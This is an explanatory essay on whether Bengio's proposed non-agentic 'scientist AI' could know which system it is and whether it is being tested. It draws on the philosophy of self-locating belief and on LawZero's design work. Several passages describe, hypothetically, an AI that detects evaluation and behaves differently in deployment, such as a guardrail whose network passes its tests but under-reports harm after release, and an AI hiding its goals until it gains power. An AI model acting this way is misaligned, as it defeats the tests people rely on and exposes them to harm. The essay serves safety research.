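# Would a Scientist AI Know Which System It Is? Self-Locating Knowledge in a Non-Agentic World Model

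## What is a scientist AI, and what would it mean for it to know which system it is?

A scientist AI is a proposed kind of AI that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, and would have no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors put the idea forward in 2025 as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act on their own and which the leading AI companies are competing to build. If a user asked a scientist AI whether a certain drug would work against a lung disease, it would answer with a probability.

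Such a system would learn largely from human writing, which describes how companies train neural networks, test them before release and then put them to use. A scientist AI that learned this well would hold accurate beliefs about neural networks in general, and perhaps about one particular network that matches its own description in every detail. It might hold these beliefs without representing the fact that it is that network, or that somebody is currently training, testing or using it, and the safety of the design may depend on whether it represents these facts.

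### The 2025 design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into two parts. The first is a world model, which generates theories to explain the observations it receives. A theory is a partial causal account, made up of statements that are either true or false and a description of which ones cause which others. Many of the statements concern things that nobody observed. The second part, called the inference machine, is a neural network that takes a question, some context and a candidate answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true given the theories.

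The board game Go shows the reason for separating a description of how the world works from the skill of answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, while playing it well takes a large neural network. The description of the world may likewise be far more compact than the question-answering skill. Once a system has that description, it can generate as many practice examples as its computers allow and use them to train the part that answers questions.

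An ordinary language model learns to predict which words come next, so it is likely to produce sentences that many people write. Bengio and colleagues want the scientist AI to treat the fact that someone wrote a sentence as an observation, and to work out separately whether the sentence is true. They foresee scientists using the system for research, including research on building safer AI, and developers using it as a guardrail. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that estimate stayed below a set limit.

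The plan is to make a guardrail in the short term by further training an existing language model, and to train the inference machine from scratch in the long term. The difference matters for self-knowledge because the guardrail would start out with whatever the language model had already learned about being an AI.

### Priors, posteriors and amortized inference

Both parts of the system are based on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. The starting probabilities are called the prior. In the 2025 proposal, the prior favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. The system then multiplies each theory's prior by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. The posterior is the set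 of these products, rescaled to add up to one.

Bengio and colleagues use wet grass as their illustration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rains on 20% of nights, and that the lawn is wet in the morning with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.1 after a dry night, because of dew or a sprinkler. The probability of rain and a wet lawn is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of a dry night and a wet lawn is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. For someone who sees a wet lawn, the posterior probability of rain is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, up from a prior of 0.2.

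The answer to a further question, such as whether the road outside is also wet, depends on both explanations. If the road is wet with probability 0.95 after rain and 0.05 otherwise, the probability that it is wet is 0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.05, or about 0.67. Statisticians call this weighted average the posterior predictive, and the inference machine should return it. The Scientist AI proposal includes this averaging for a safety reason. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the average still reflects the possible harm, whereas a system that settled on one theory might miss it.

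With two explanations the sum takes a few seconds. With thirty unknown causes, each present or absent, there are more than a billion combinations, and a realistic world model would have far more than thirty causes. Amortized inference avoids this calculation by training a network once, using a lot of computation, to produce the same answers quickly. In the simplest version, the world model generates a thousand imaginary nights. About 260 of them end with a wet lawn, and it rained on about 180 of those. The network is given only the state of the lawn, must assign a probability to rain, and is penalized for assigning a low probability to what happened. For a wet lawn, the answer with the lowest average penalty is about 0.69, and after enough training the network produces it in a single pass without doing the sum.

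The authors favour more elaborate training methods than this one, but those methods involve the same trade-off and have the same drawback, which is that a trained network only approximates the posterior. They argue that more computing power brings the network closer to the posterior, with an exact match as the limit, but concede that researchers had so far tried these methods only on narrow subjects with short theories. In 2025 nobody had shown that the methods work at the scale of a leading language model.

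### The project in late 2026

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Its main theoretical work so far, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), came out in July 2026. Bengio and his colleagues rename the trained network at the core of the design the Predictor. They surround it with a scaffold, which is ordinary, inspectable code that sends questions to the Predictor and decides which answers to release. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. One assumption is that no training signal rewards the network for the effects of its answers on the world.

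The paper leaves a good deal to build. For example, it lists requirements for the step that turns raw text into statements fit for training, but gives no finished algorithm. *The Scientist AI*, an undated overview for general readers by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. On 16 September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, which LawZero (2026) says will pay for more researchers, dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin.

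The organisation's eventual product is less settled. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, found about 40 people at work there in July. Their immediate aim was a guardrail that could attach to other companies' models, and a vice-president said that an entirely new model would come "maybe at the end". In November, Be Giant's magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* gave 2027 as the year LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products. For now, evidence about what a scientist AI would know about itself has to come from the design on paper and from experiments on other kinds of model.

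### Why its designers call it non-agentic

Bengio and colleagues begin their case for the design by dividing agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A patient with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but cannot move, has none, however intelligent.

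Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to define. The paper defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a program that sorts images into two classes, and has learned only to match the frequencies in its data, has no preference. If its designer gives one of the classes double weight, it gains a very slight preference.

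They then claim that an AI needs all three components to escape human control in the ways they fear, so taking away any one would remove most of the danger. A scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its design deliberately cuts back both of the other components for redundancy. It has few affordances, because it can only return a probability, and its training is supposed to leave it without goals.

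This holds for the network and its training, but not for everything people might build with it. The authors say that a user could turn a scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answers and feeding the results back in. Even a system that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read the answers.

Bengio and colleagues conclude from their analysis of agency that the scientist AI "has no situational awareness and no persistent goals". Situational awareness is a system's ability to identify and use facts about itself and its present circumstances, such as which model it is, who is running it and whether the current question belongs to a test. Bengio and colleagues use a more demanding definition that combines all three components of agency: the means to observe one's own place in the world, a lasting internal state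 that keeps one directed toward one's goals, and enough short-term memory to reason about both. If situational awareness includes pursuing goals, a system without goals lacks it almost by definition. That leaves open whether the same system could identify and use facts about itself.

They also make an engineering argument. Each question goes to a fresh copy of the network, so the scientist AI keeps no memory of earlier exchanges, and the same question always gets the same answer. The system therefore can't keep a running record of its situation, but it might still be able to work the situation out afresh each time from two sources. The first is the network's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its outputs. These stay the same from one question to the next and hold whatever the network learned about AI systems. The second is the question itself, which may contain clues such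 as a date or a description of the software asking it.

The authors recognize the second of these, warning that a hidden agent inside the network might infer its situation from the contents of a question. They recommend leaving out any mention of the AI or, where that is impossible, asking about a hypothetical world in which the AI is cut off from everything else. Elsewhere, when they define the system, they say only that it has no "built-in" situational awareness. The argument from missing memory supports that weaker claim much better than the flat denial.

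### A network that fits the description

Three stages of a network's development and use matter for this question. In training, software repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. In testing, developers keep the weights fixed, run the network on questions they choose and study the answers, usually to decide whether to release it. In deployment, the answers go to people or programs that rely on them.

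Suppose a network assigns probability 0.99 to the statement "a network with these specifications is being tested in March 2027", where the specifications give the network's size, internal design and maker. Suppose also that it is March 2027, the specifications are the network's own, and its developers are testing it. The estimate is then excellent, but it doesn't show whether the network treats itself as the network in the statement. A journalist who had read the developers' published plans could also arrive at 0.99 without believing that she was being tested.

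The network and the journalist share general knowledge, which anyone can state without the words "I", "here" or "now". Philosophers call this knowledge *de dicto*. "This network is being tested now" expresses a self-locating belief, or belief *de se*, which is a belief about which thing in the world one is, or where or when one is. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a belief is further knowledge or only a different way of holding the general knowledge.

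The two would have different effects in practice. The general statement alone has no bearing on the particular question that the network is processing. Adding the self-locating one implies that whoever asked the question probably knows the right answer already and that nobody will act on the reply. A network that represented its own position could let these conclusions influence its answers. Conversely, a network might infer from a question's wording that it is being tested, without representing its own size or maker.

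If a system has no memory and always gives the same answer to the same question, it can answer differently in testing and in deployment only where its input differs. Test questions often look different from real ones. Developers may also interfere with the network's internal workings in one stage and not in another, which could also leave a trace. Researchers at LawZero found that several language models could detect when someone had blanked out or added noise to part of their internal activity. Some developers blank out activity during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use this to recognize that it is in training.

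Safety tests are useful only if a system behaves the same way afterwards. Bengio and colleagues describe how an AI with hidden goals, but too little power to pursue them openly, would have reason to behave well until its position improved. In the 2026 paper, they list as a documented problem that current AI systems are increasingly able to detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour to suit.

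Suppose a scientist AI serves as a guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 5% probability of causing harm. In testing, its network accurately gives a dangerous action a 30% probability, but in deployment it gives the same kind of action 1%. The guardrail would then pass its tests but fail to block the action in deployment. To produce this pattern on purpose, the network would have to distinguish testing from deployment, at least well enough to respond to some cue that differs between them. It would also need a reason to prefer the lower number in deployment, which LawZero's designers say their training never gives it.

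## Is knowing which system one is more than knowing facts about the world?

The case that self-locating belief goes beyond general knowledge about the world rests largely on two 1979 papers, by the philosophers John Perry and David Lewis. Perry argues that general beliefs can't explain what people do. Lewis's best-known example is about what someone might fail to know, and would work even if nobody in it did anything. Perry's argument may not apply to a system without goals, because it depends on action.

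### Perry's trail of sugar

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to point out the mess. The trail grew thicker each time he went round. Eventually he realized that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to straighten it.

Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He would express his new belief as "I am making a mess", and this belief is hard to describe without the word "I". "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had forgotten his own name, he could have believed that sentence and kept searching. Likewise, "The only bearded philosopher in the store is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he believed that he was that philosopher.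 The description might also not fit him. If Perry had shaved and forgotten about it, he would not be the bearded philosopher, but his belief that he was making a mess would still be true.

Pointing at the right man doesn't help either. Perry imagines seeing his own reflection in a mirror at the end of the aisle and taking it for another shopper. He then believes that the man he sees, who is in fact himself, is making a mess, and he pushes his cart faster.

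"I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls an indexical essential when replacing it with another term spoils the explanation of what someone did. In his example for "now", a professor knows that a meeting starts at noon, but he sits in his office until he comes to believe that it starts now.

Another of his examples is closer to the situation of a system that learns from text. Two lost campers could believe every sentence in the same guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside.

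Perry's solution is to distinguish what a person believes from the state in which the person believes it. Every shopper who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, which is why they all look into their carts, but each has a belief about a different person. Perry and a bystander can both believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the "I" state. On this view, a self-locating belief need not add any fact to what someone knows. It is a particular way of believing something, and Perry distinguishes it from other ways because doing so helps explain and predict behaviour.

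### Lewis's two gods

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who live in the same world and know every truth about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that they might see every part of their world equally well, so that neither can tell where he is looking from.

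If each god found out which one he was, he would know more than he does now. Yet Lewis has stipulated that both gods already know every truth about their world. He concludes that they lack a different kind of knowledge, which he describes as ascribing a property to oneself. The god on the tallest mountain would ascribe to himself the property of living there, which the other god lacks. Lewis treats ordinary belief as a special case of self-ascription. To believe that a glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does.

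The example of the two gods has to be strange, as Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022). Ordinary people nearly always have some description that they take to fit only themselves, and they can learn where they are from general information about whoever fits that description.

Lewis considers this possibility using Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library without learning who or where he is. He might read enough to conclude that exactly one person is having the visual experience he is now having, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, on floor six. He could then work out who and where he is, but only by relying on his belief that he himself is having that experience, which is already a self-locating belief.

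A network might be in a similar position. From its training data it could learn that exactly one network is processing a certain question at a certain time, and that the network processing it is in testing. To conclude "this network is in testing", it would also have to represent the question as one that it is itself processing. Lewis's argument doesn't settle whether receiving the question as input amounts to representing it that way.

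Lewis thinks general knowledge can leave out the knower's position without being defective. He compares it to a portable map, which represents the countryside correctly even though no dot marks the reader's location. A world model could likewise be accurate without identifying any network as its own.

### Centred worlds

Lewis notes that the philosopher W. V. Quine had already described a suitable formal tool. Quine considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to be on a roof. One possible world contains two such cats, one safe on a roof and the other in the dog's jaws. Whether the cat wants this world depends on which of the two it is. Quine therefore marked a point inside the world, at the position of one cat. A possible world with a marked individual and time is called a centred world.

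Ordinary belief assigns a probability P(w) to each possible world w, and these probabilities add up to one. The probability of a general statement is the sum of P(w) over the worlds where it is true. Self-locating belief assigns a probability to each triple (w, i, t), in which i is an individual in world w at time t. Adding up the triples that belong to one world gives back that world's ordinary probability:

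P(w) = sum over all i and t of P(w, i, t)

The calculation does not work in reverse, because many different assignments to the triples give the same P(w).

Suppose there are two possible worlds, considered at a single time t, and each contains two networks, A and B, which differ in size and maker. In world w₁, developers are testing A while the public uses B. In w₂, they are testing B while the public uses A. If a system assigns probability 0.7 to w₁ and 0.3 to w₂, this fixes all its general probabilities, including 0.7 for "A is in testing", 0.3 for "B is in testing" and 1 for "exactly one of them is in testing".

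Suppose also that the system is certain that it is either A or B. Let *a* be the fraction of w₁'s probability that it assigns to being A, and *b* the corresponding fraction for w₂. Then:

P(this network is in testing) = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*)

The general probabilities don't constrain *a* and *b*, so the result can be anything from 0 to 1. The table gives four of the possible assignments.

| | Sure that it is A | Sure that it is in testing | Sure that it is in deployment | Evenly divided |
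|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁, A, t): testing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 |
| (w₁, B, t): deployment | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| (w₂, A, t): deployment | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| (w₂, B, t): testing | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| **"This network is in testing"** | **0.70** | **1** | **0** | **0.50** |
| **"This network is A"** | **1** | **0.70** | **0.30** | **0.50** |

A developer who asked only general questions would get the same answers from all four systems and could not discover which of them believed it was in testing. The second column also shows that a system can be certain of its stage without being certain which system it is, since the system there assigns only a 0.7 probability to being A. How a system should divide the probability within each world is a separate dispute.

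Lewis uses Lingens again to show why a decision may depend on the centre. Lingens now knows that one amnesiac is lost at Stanford and should go downstairs, while another is lost in Harvard's Widener Library and should go up. He also knows that he is one of the two. In a world where both men go down, only the man at Stanford gets out. Lingens can't say whether that world is good or bad for him until he knows which man he is.

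Lewis expected that replacing ordinary worlds with centred ones would change very little in the theory of rational choice. Egan and Titelbaum point out a difficulty with learning over time. Under the standard Bayesian rule, anyone who becomes certain of something stays certain. At 11:30 Perry's professor is certain that it isn't yet noon, but at noon he has to give up that certainty.

A network that keeps no memory between questions has no earlier answer to revise, but its weights were still set during training. Perry mentions Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years in the same belief state he fell asleep in, and so falsely believes he is a young man. If training left a network with a fixed belief that it was in training, that belief would likewise become false when the network was released.

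### The sceptics

These examples have led to two claims, which the philosopher Andreas Stokke calls Essentialism and Exceptionalism. Essentialism holds that self-locating thoughts are necessary for intentional action, and Exceptionalism holds that such thoughts require a new account of belief. A person can accept one and reject the other.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attacked both in their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical*. Against Exceptionalism, they retell the supermarket story with Superman and his alter ego Clark Kent. A shopper wants to tell Clark Kent that he is making a mess, but keeps walking past Superman. The shopper speaks to Superman only after learning that he is Clark Kent. Here too, swapping one name for the other spoils the explanation of what the shopper does, although neither name is an indexical. Philosophers have known since Gottlob Frege's work in the nineteenth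 century that a person can believe something of an object under one name and not under another, and Cappelen and Dever see Perry's case as one more example. Ofra Magidor, in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), likewise argues that self-locating beliefs give no reason to replace possible worlds with centred ones.

Cappelen and Dever (2017) set out the argument against Essentialism at greater length in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*. In their example, François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks under the table, so he ducks. They consider this explanation complete, although none of the beliefs in it contains an "I".

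One objection is that a bystander, Anais, could have the same beliefs and desire as François without ducking. Cappelen and Dever can answer that the two differ in what they can do, because François can directly make François duck and Anais can't.

Cappelen and Dever also describe a robot, Robbie, that builds a map of its surroundings from cameras and satellite signals. Robbie appears on the map as one object among many, with the label R. A program finds the book nearest to R, moves R's arms towards it and puts the book on a table. Cappelen and Dever then give Robbie a set of target maps and have it act whenever its surroundings come close enough to matching one of them. They say that Robbie now acts in the full sense, although it doesn't know which object on the map it is. The wiring between R and the motors ensures that Robbie moves its own arms, a role that a self-locating belief might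 otherwise have played.

Ruth Millikan made a related proposal much earlier, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). She argues that guiding action is not part of an indexical's function. People could instead have a private name in thought for the person whose body they know how to move, and this name would refer to that person as any other name does. Egan and Titelbaum reply that such people would still have self-locating thoughts, just without indexicals.

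Robert Stalnaker accepts that the gods are ignorant of something but describes their ignorance with ordinary possible worlds. Another possible world matches theirs in every describable respect, except that the two gods have swapped places. A god who doesn't know which god he is doesn't know which of these worlds is actual. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains Stalnaker's account, information about one's own position is information about where a particular individual is.

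Lewis had considered a view of this kind in 1979. He supposed that a god also knew which of the two matching worlds was his, and argued that the god might still not know which mountain in that world he lived on. On Stalnaker's account this is impossible, because anyone who knows every truth about which particular individual is where must also know who he is.

The example of networks A and B has much the same result on either view. On Stalnaker's, each of the two worlds splits into two, one where this particular network is A and one where it is B. This gives four worlds instead of four centred worlds, with the same probabilities as before. A description of the world that includes only sizes, makers and dates still doesn't settle which of the four is actual. A system that learns from such descriptions therefore lacks the same information whichever philosopher is right about how to represent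 it.

### The replies

In *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, Dilip Ninan defends Exceptionalism but agrees with the sceptics that many of the famous examples raise only general problems about belief. In one, a madman called Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Lewis thought this belief was a difficulty for the ordinary theory because there is no possible world in which Heimson is Hume. But if Heimson's wife believes that her husband is Hume, her belief creates the same difficulty, even though it isn't about herself.

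Ninan thinks one problem does arise only for self-locating belief. Philosophers have expected the content of a belief, meaning what the person believes, to explain action and also to show when people agree. François and Anais agree that François is about to be shot, but they act differently. Two people who each think "I am about to be shot" will both duck, but one may be right and the other wrong. In these cases, no single content can explain both action and agreement. *The philosophical significance of the De Se* (2017), by Manuel García-Carpintero, concludes that philosophers must give up either the assumption that different people can share a content or the assumption that a content is true or false for everyone alike.

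The Superman story has no counterpart to this. Two people who both believe that Superman is making a mess agree, and they are either both right or both wrong. The parallel therefore shows that Perry's replacement test proves less than he thought, but it does not weaken Ninan's argument.

The replies on Essentialism are less conclusive. Joel Smith surveys them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*. Ninan observes that François and Anais can both duck, so a difference in ability doesn't explain why only François does. Stephan Torre supposes that Anais has a magical power to make François duck but doesn't know it. She presumably wouldn't use the power, which suggests that an agent must also believe that an action is available to her.

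José Luis Bermúdez argues that François could hold every belief in the impersonal explanation and still not duck, because he thinks he is somebody else. Magidor's point that many things can prevent an action counts against this argument. A paralysed man, for example, wouldn't duck either, whatever he believed.

Daniel Morgan also rejects Bermúdez's argument, because a private name of Millikan's kind might play the same role as "I". But he accepts a similar argument about time, because he finds it implausible that any thought without an indexical could play the same role as "now". This distinction also applies to networks. A fixed label in the weights could keep referring to the same network for as long as it exists, but a label reading "in training" would be wrong once the network was released.

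In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that there are, in the sense he meant in 1979. Cappelen and Dever need only one convincing case to refute the claim that every possible action requires a self-locating belief, and Robbie's seems to be one. But such a case doesn't show how people act, and Egan and Titelbaum suggest that self-locating attitudes might be essential for human beings even if they aren't for every possible agent.

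### A system that does not act

Perry's shopper wanted to stop the mess, and without that wish, the belief "I am making a mess" would not have led him to touch the sack. Perry argues that self-locating beliefs are needed to explain certain actions. It doesn't follow that a system must take those actions, or have goals at all, to hold such beliefs.

One way to close the gap is to add the premise that a state counts as a self-locating belief only if it guides action. Lewis comes close to this by defining beliefs and desires by their role in causing behaviour. But if that definition is applied strictly, a system without desires may have no beliefs at all, even about lung disease. On a looser standard, the system believes that a drug works if it reliably returns a high probability when asked. By that standard, it could also believe that it is in testing, because the systems in the second and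 third columns of the table would give opposite answers to the question "Is the network answering this in testing?"

A self-locating belief can improve a forecast without prompting an action. In one of Lewis's examples, an insomniac lies awake wondering what time it is, although he knows the date and that he will be awake all night. If he learned that it was five in the morning, he would expect daylight sooner, even if he never got out of bed. A network could likewise use a self-locating belief to predict what the person asking already knew. Another possible premise is that training produces only what a system can use, and that a system without goals could not use a self-locating belief. Lewis's example counts against the second half of this premise. Self-location would be useless to a scientist AI only if none of the questions it learns to answer depended on expectations like the insomniac's.

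The argument from the two gods leads to a different conclusion. If the gods lack a piece of information, then a system that doesn't act could also have or lack it. This assumes that the gods' predicament is possible, that what they lack is knowledge, and that a system can hold such knowledge without acting on it. All three assumptions are plausible, and the insomniac example supports the third, but they show only that a scientist AI could locate itself. To show that it would, we also need to assume that something in its training data or scoring favours one column of the table over the others. General facts about networks A and B don't favour any column.

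The information would also be of little use by itself. Salje's *The Essential Non-Indexical* adds a third god, who can't identify himself with anything he knows by description. A network in that position might represent a question as one it was processing, but could not apply to itself anything it had read about neural networks.

If Cappelen and Dever are right, the absence of self-locating belief is also less reassuring than it sounds. Robbie moves the book without knowing which object Robbie is. Similarly, a guardrail's network might lower its estimates of harm whenever its input implied that "network A" was in deployment. If that network was itself network A, it would pass its tests and fail after release, as in the earlier example, without representing that it was A.

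## What happens to "I", "here" and "now" in a scientist AI's training data?

A system can't work out which network it is from general facts about neural networks, but human writing also contains words like "I", "here" and "today". Chatbots produce sentences such as "I am a language model and I am being tested", and these end up online too. In the 2026 design, developers must rewrite all text before the Predictor learns from it. They turn it into statements that are true or false, most of them about who said what and when, a step Bengio and his co-authors call contextualization.

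### Statements, observations and communication acts

Bengio and colleagues begin with a set of valid statements. A statement is valid if it describes a property of the world that is definitely either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" is not valid, and "Red is the best color" is not valid either, because it expresses a preference. Adding context makes it valid, as in "Yoshua prefers the color red over others".

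The world model has one variable, v_s, for each valid statement *s*. This variable equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An observation is a statement that the developers record as true, and the dataset is a long list of observations. The system has to infer whether every other statement is true.

Each observation must be either a factual observation or a communication act, and its wording must show which. A factual observation gives a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result. A communication act records what a named source said, where and when. For example, the dataset might record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true even though the claim is false. Statements from ordinary sources count as communication acts by default, so communication acts will make up most of the dataset.

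Whenever the network learns from a communication act in which someone claims X, it must still estimate the probability that X is true, treating X as one of the unobserved hypotheses that could explain the record. A component called the Explainer proposes these hypotheses. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that even a great many people calling the Earth flat would not lead such a system to conclude that it is. Given the rest of the data, a shared false belief would explain those records better.

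So far, contextualization exists only as a list of requirements. Bengio agreed with his interviewer that the plan is to have existing language models label who said what, when and where. The boundary between factual statements and communication acts is not quite settled. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, but Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on an earlier version of the method, put claims in scientific papers among the communication acts.

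### Three sentences, converted by hand

Fornasiere and colleagues contrast "Newton has an apple" with "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". In the second, the "I" is inside quotation marks, and the sentence is true whether or not Newton had an apple.

The table applies the same method to three invented sentences. Acme is an imaginary company, and Acme-4 is its language model.

| Original text | Record in the dataset | Hypothesis that receives a probability |
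|---|---|---|
| A thermometer at Montreal's airport displays "4 °C here now" | The air temperature at Montreal's airport was 4 °C at noon on 3 March 2026 | None needed |
| Acme's blog: "We started testing our new model here today" | Acme stated on its blog on 3 March 2026: "We started testing our new model here today" | Acme started testing Acme-4 in Montreal on 3 March 2026 |
| Acme-4, during a test: "I am a language model and I am being tested" | Acme-4 produced this text on 4 March 2026, in a transcript that Acme published: "I am a language model and I am being tested" | Acme-4 is a language model, and someone was testing it on 4 March 2026 |

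The thermometer's record has no quotation marks, so the converter has to replace both "here" and "now". The other two records keep the original words as a quotation. Someone who reads that Acme-4 produced the words "I am being tested" learns about Acme-4 but not about themselves.

The hypotheses take more work. The converter can identify "we" and "I" from the source and "today" from the timestamp. But the required information doesn't include a place, and the venue is a blog, so the converter has to infer "here" from something else, such as Acme's address. It also has to find out which model was new. If Acme published the transcript a week after the test and the record kept only the publication date, the hypothesis would give the wrong day. If a novelist had written the third sentence for a robot character, replacing "I" with the name of the source would produce the hypothesis that the novelist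 is a language model.

Bengio and colleagues give no rule for these replacements, and one of their remarks fits first-person sentences badly. They expect the same string of words to name both a source's claim and the hypothesis that the claim is true, which should encourage the network to give both the same meaning. That works for "The Earth is flat", but "I am being tested" is true for some speakers and false for others, and a single variable can't equal 1 for Acme-4 and 0 for the novelist. Strictly, the sentence is not a valid statement, so the converter has to write a separate hypothesis for each speaker and time.

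### Quine's eternal sentences

What W. V. Quine called "eternal sentences" avoid this problem, because their truth value doesn't depend on who utters them, where or when. "It is raining" becomes eternal once someone adds a place and a date and reads the verb as having no tense. "I" can be replaced with a name or a description. An eternal sentence can also contain "I" inside a quotation. For example, "Acme-4 produced the text 'I am being tested' on 4 March 2026" has the same truth value for a reader in 2040 as for Acme's engineers.

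A valid statement has to be eternal, or very nearly so, because it has only one variable and so only one truth value in any possible world. The paper's own short examples don't quite meet this standard. Many people are called Yoshua, and whether one of them prefers blue can change over time. A full name and a date would solve both problems. Tense is probably the larger practical difficulty. The truth of "Acme is testing a new model" depends on when someone wrote it, but the sentence contains none of the obvious indexicals, so a converter that looked only for "I", "here" and "now" would miss it.

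Because of this restriction, the world model's probabilities are also defined over complete assignments of truth values to statements. These are ordinary possible worlds, with no individual or time marked as "I" or "now". In the earlier example of networks A and B, the model could give "A is in testing" a probability of 0.7. It would have no variable for "this network is in testing", so it could not distinguish the four columns of that table.

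### How an ordinary language model learns from the same text

An ordinary language model first learns by continuing text. Given "I am a language model and I am being", it has to assign a high probability to the word that came next in the original. *KoCo* (2026) explains that the usual method treats the documents as flat sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Often nothing in the sequence shows who "I" refers to. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) notes a similar problem with "here" and "now". Raw text often lacks explicit markers of time and place, which makes it harder for a model to connect events with the right people and things.

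A model trained this way learns how to produce first-person sentences and how other people use them. Later training can then make it act as an assistant that calls itself "I". Bengio told 80,000 Hours that users can only ask an ordinary language model how some person would respond, although they can choose which sort of person. The Predictor instead has to estimate the probability that Acme-4 produced the sentence, and the probability that someone was in fact testing Acme-4.

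LawZero's reason for the change is safety. It cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text mentioning undesirable behaviour makes AI systems more likely to behave that way. LawZero expects contextualization to remove the incentive to imitate such text, but this is a prediction about a system that nobody has yet built at scale.

Some developers already add information about sources to ordinary training. In the *KoCo* experiments, models trained with a description of each document's origin and type learned about 30% faster and did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. This suggests source labels are practical and useful. But such a model still learns to continue the text that follows the label. A label showing that a sentence came from a chatbot transcript might even help the model write the next one in the chatbot's voice.

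### A name for the system's answers

The design includes the system in its own world model. Fornasiere and colleagues describe, in plain language, a training question about what would happen if "you" gave a certain answer to "this query". The formal version replaces both indexicals with a variable, Q̃(y|x), which stands for the answer the system releases when someone asks how probable y is, given x. The variable is meant to let the Predictor forecast the effects of that answer.

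These variables could easily make the definitions circular, because every question needs a variable for its answer and every new variable can appear in further questions. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by building the language in levels. The bottom level contains ordinary valid statements, including communication acts, and these statements can be combined using "not" and "and". Each further level adds variables for the answers to questions that the level below can express. The published definition is slightly imprecise about how the lowest levels are numbered, but an example shows the idea.

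Let *c* be "The official forecast on 31 December 2029 was for rain", let *r* be "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and let *u* be "Montreal's shops sell out of umbrellas on 1 January 2030". All three belong to the bottom level, as does the question of how probable *r* is given *c*.

The first level above it adds Q̃(*r*|*c*), the answer released to that question. Since every variable in the language is either true or false, the definition splits the answer into binary digits. With eight digits, 0.75 becomes 11000000, and the statement "the first digit is 1" means the answer was at least one half. One more digit shows whether the system released an answer.

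We can now ask how probable *u* is, given that the first digit of Q̃(*r*|*c*) is 1. That is, how probable is it that the umbrellas will sell out if the system tells people that rain is likely? The answer also has a variable, which first appears on the second level.

A question can't contain the name of the variable for its own answer. That name includes the full text of the question, so the question would have to be longer than itself.

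### Getting round the levels with a description

An ordinary description can still refer to the system's answer. Suppose the only question anyone asks LawZero's system at noon on 1 March 2027 is how probable it is that "the answer LawZero's system gives at noon on 1 March 2027 is below one half". The quoted statement is true or false, contains no indexical and doesn't use the symbol Q̃. The definition accepts any countable set of valid statements at the bottom level, so it doesn't exclude this one.

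The question is still about its own answer. If the system releases 0.9, the statement is false and should have been given a probability of 0, but if it releases 0.1, the statement is true and should have been given a probability of 1. No number would be right, though the system could withhold its answer, and Bengio and colleagues allow for questions with no self-consistent answer. The levels keep the formal definitions from being circular, as intended, but they don't stop people from describing the system. Removing every such description from the bottom level would also remove news reports about LawZero's products, so the Predictor couldn't learn from them.

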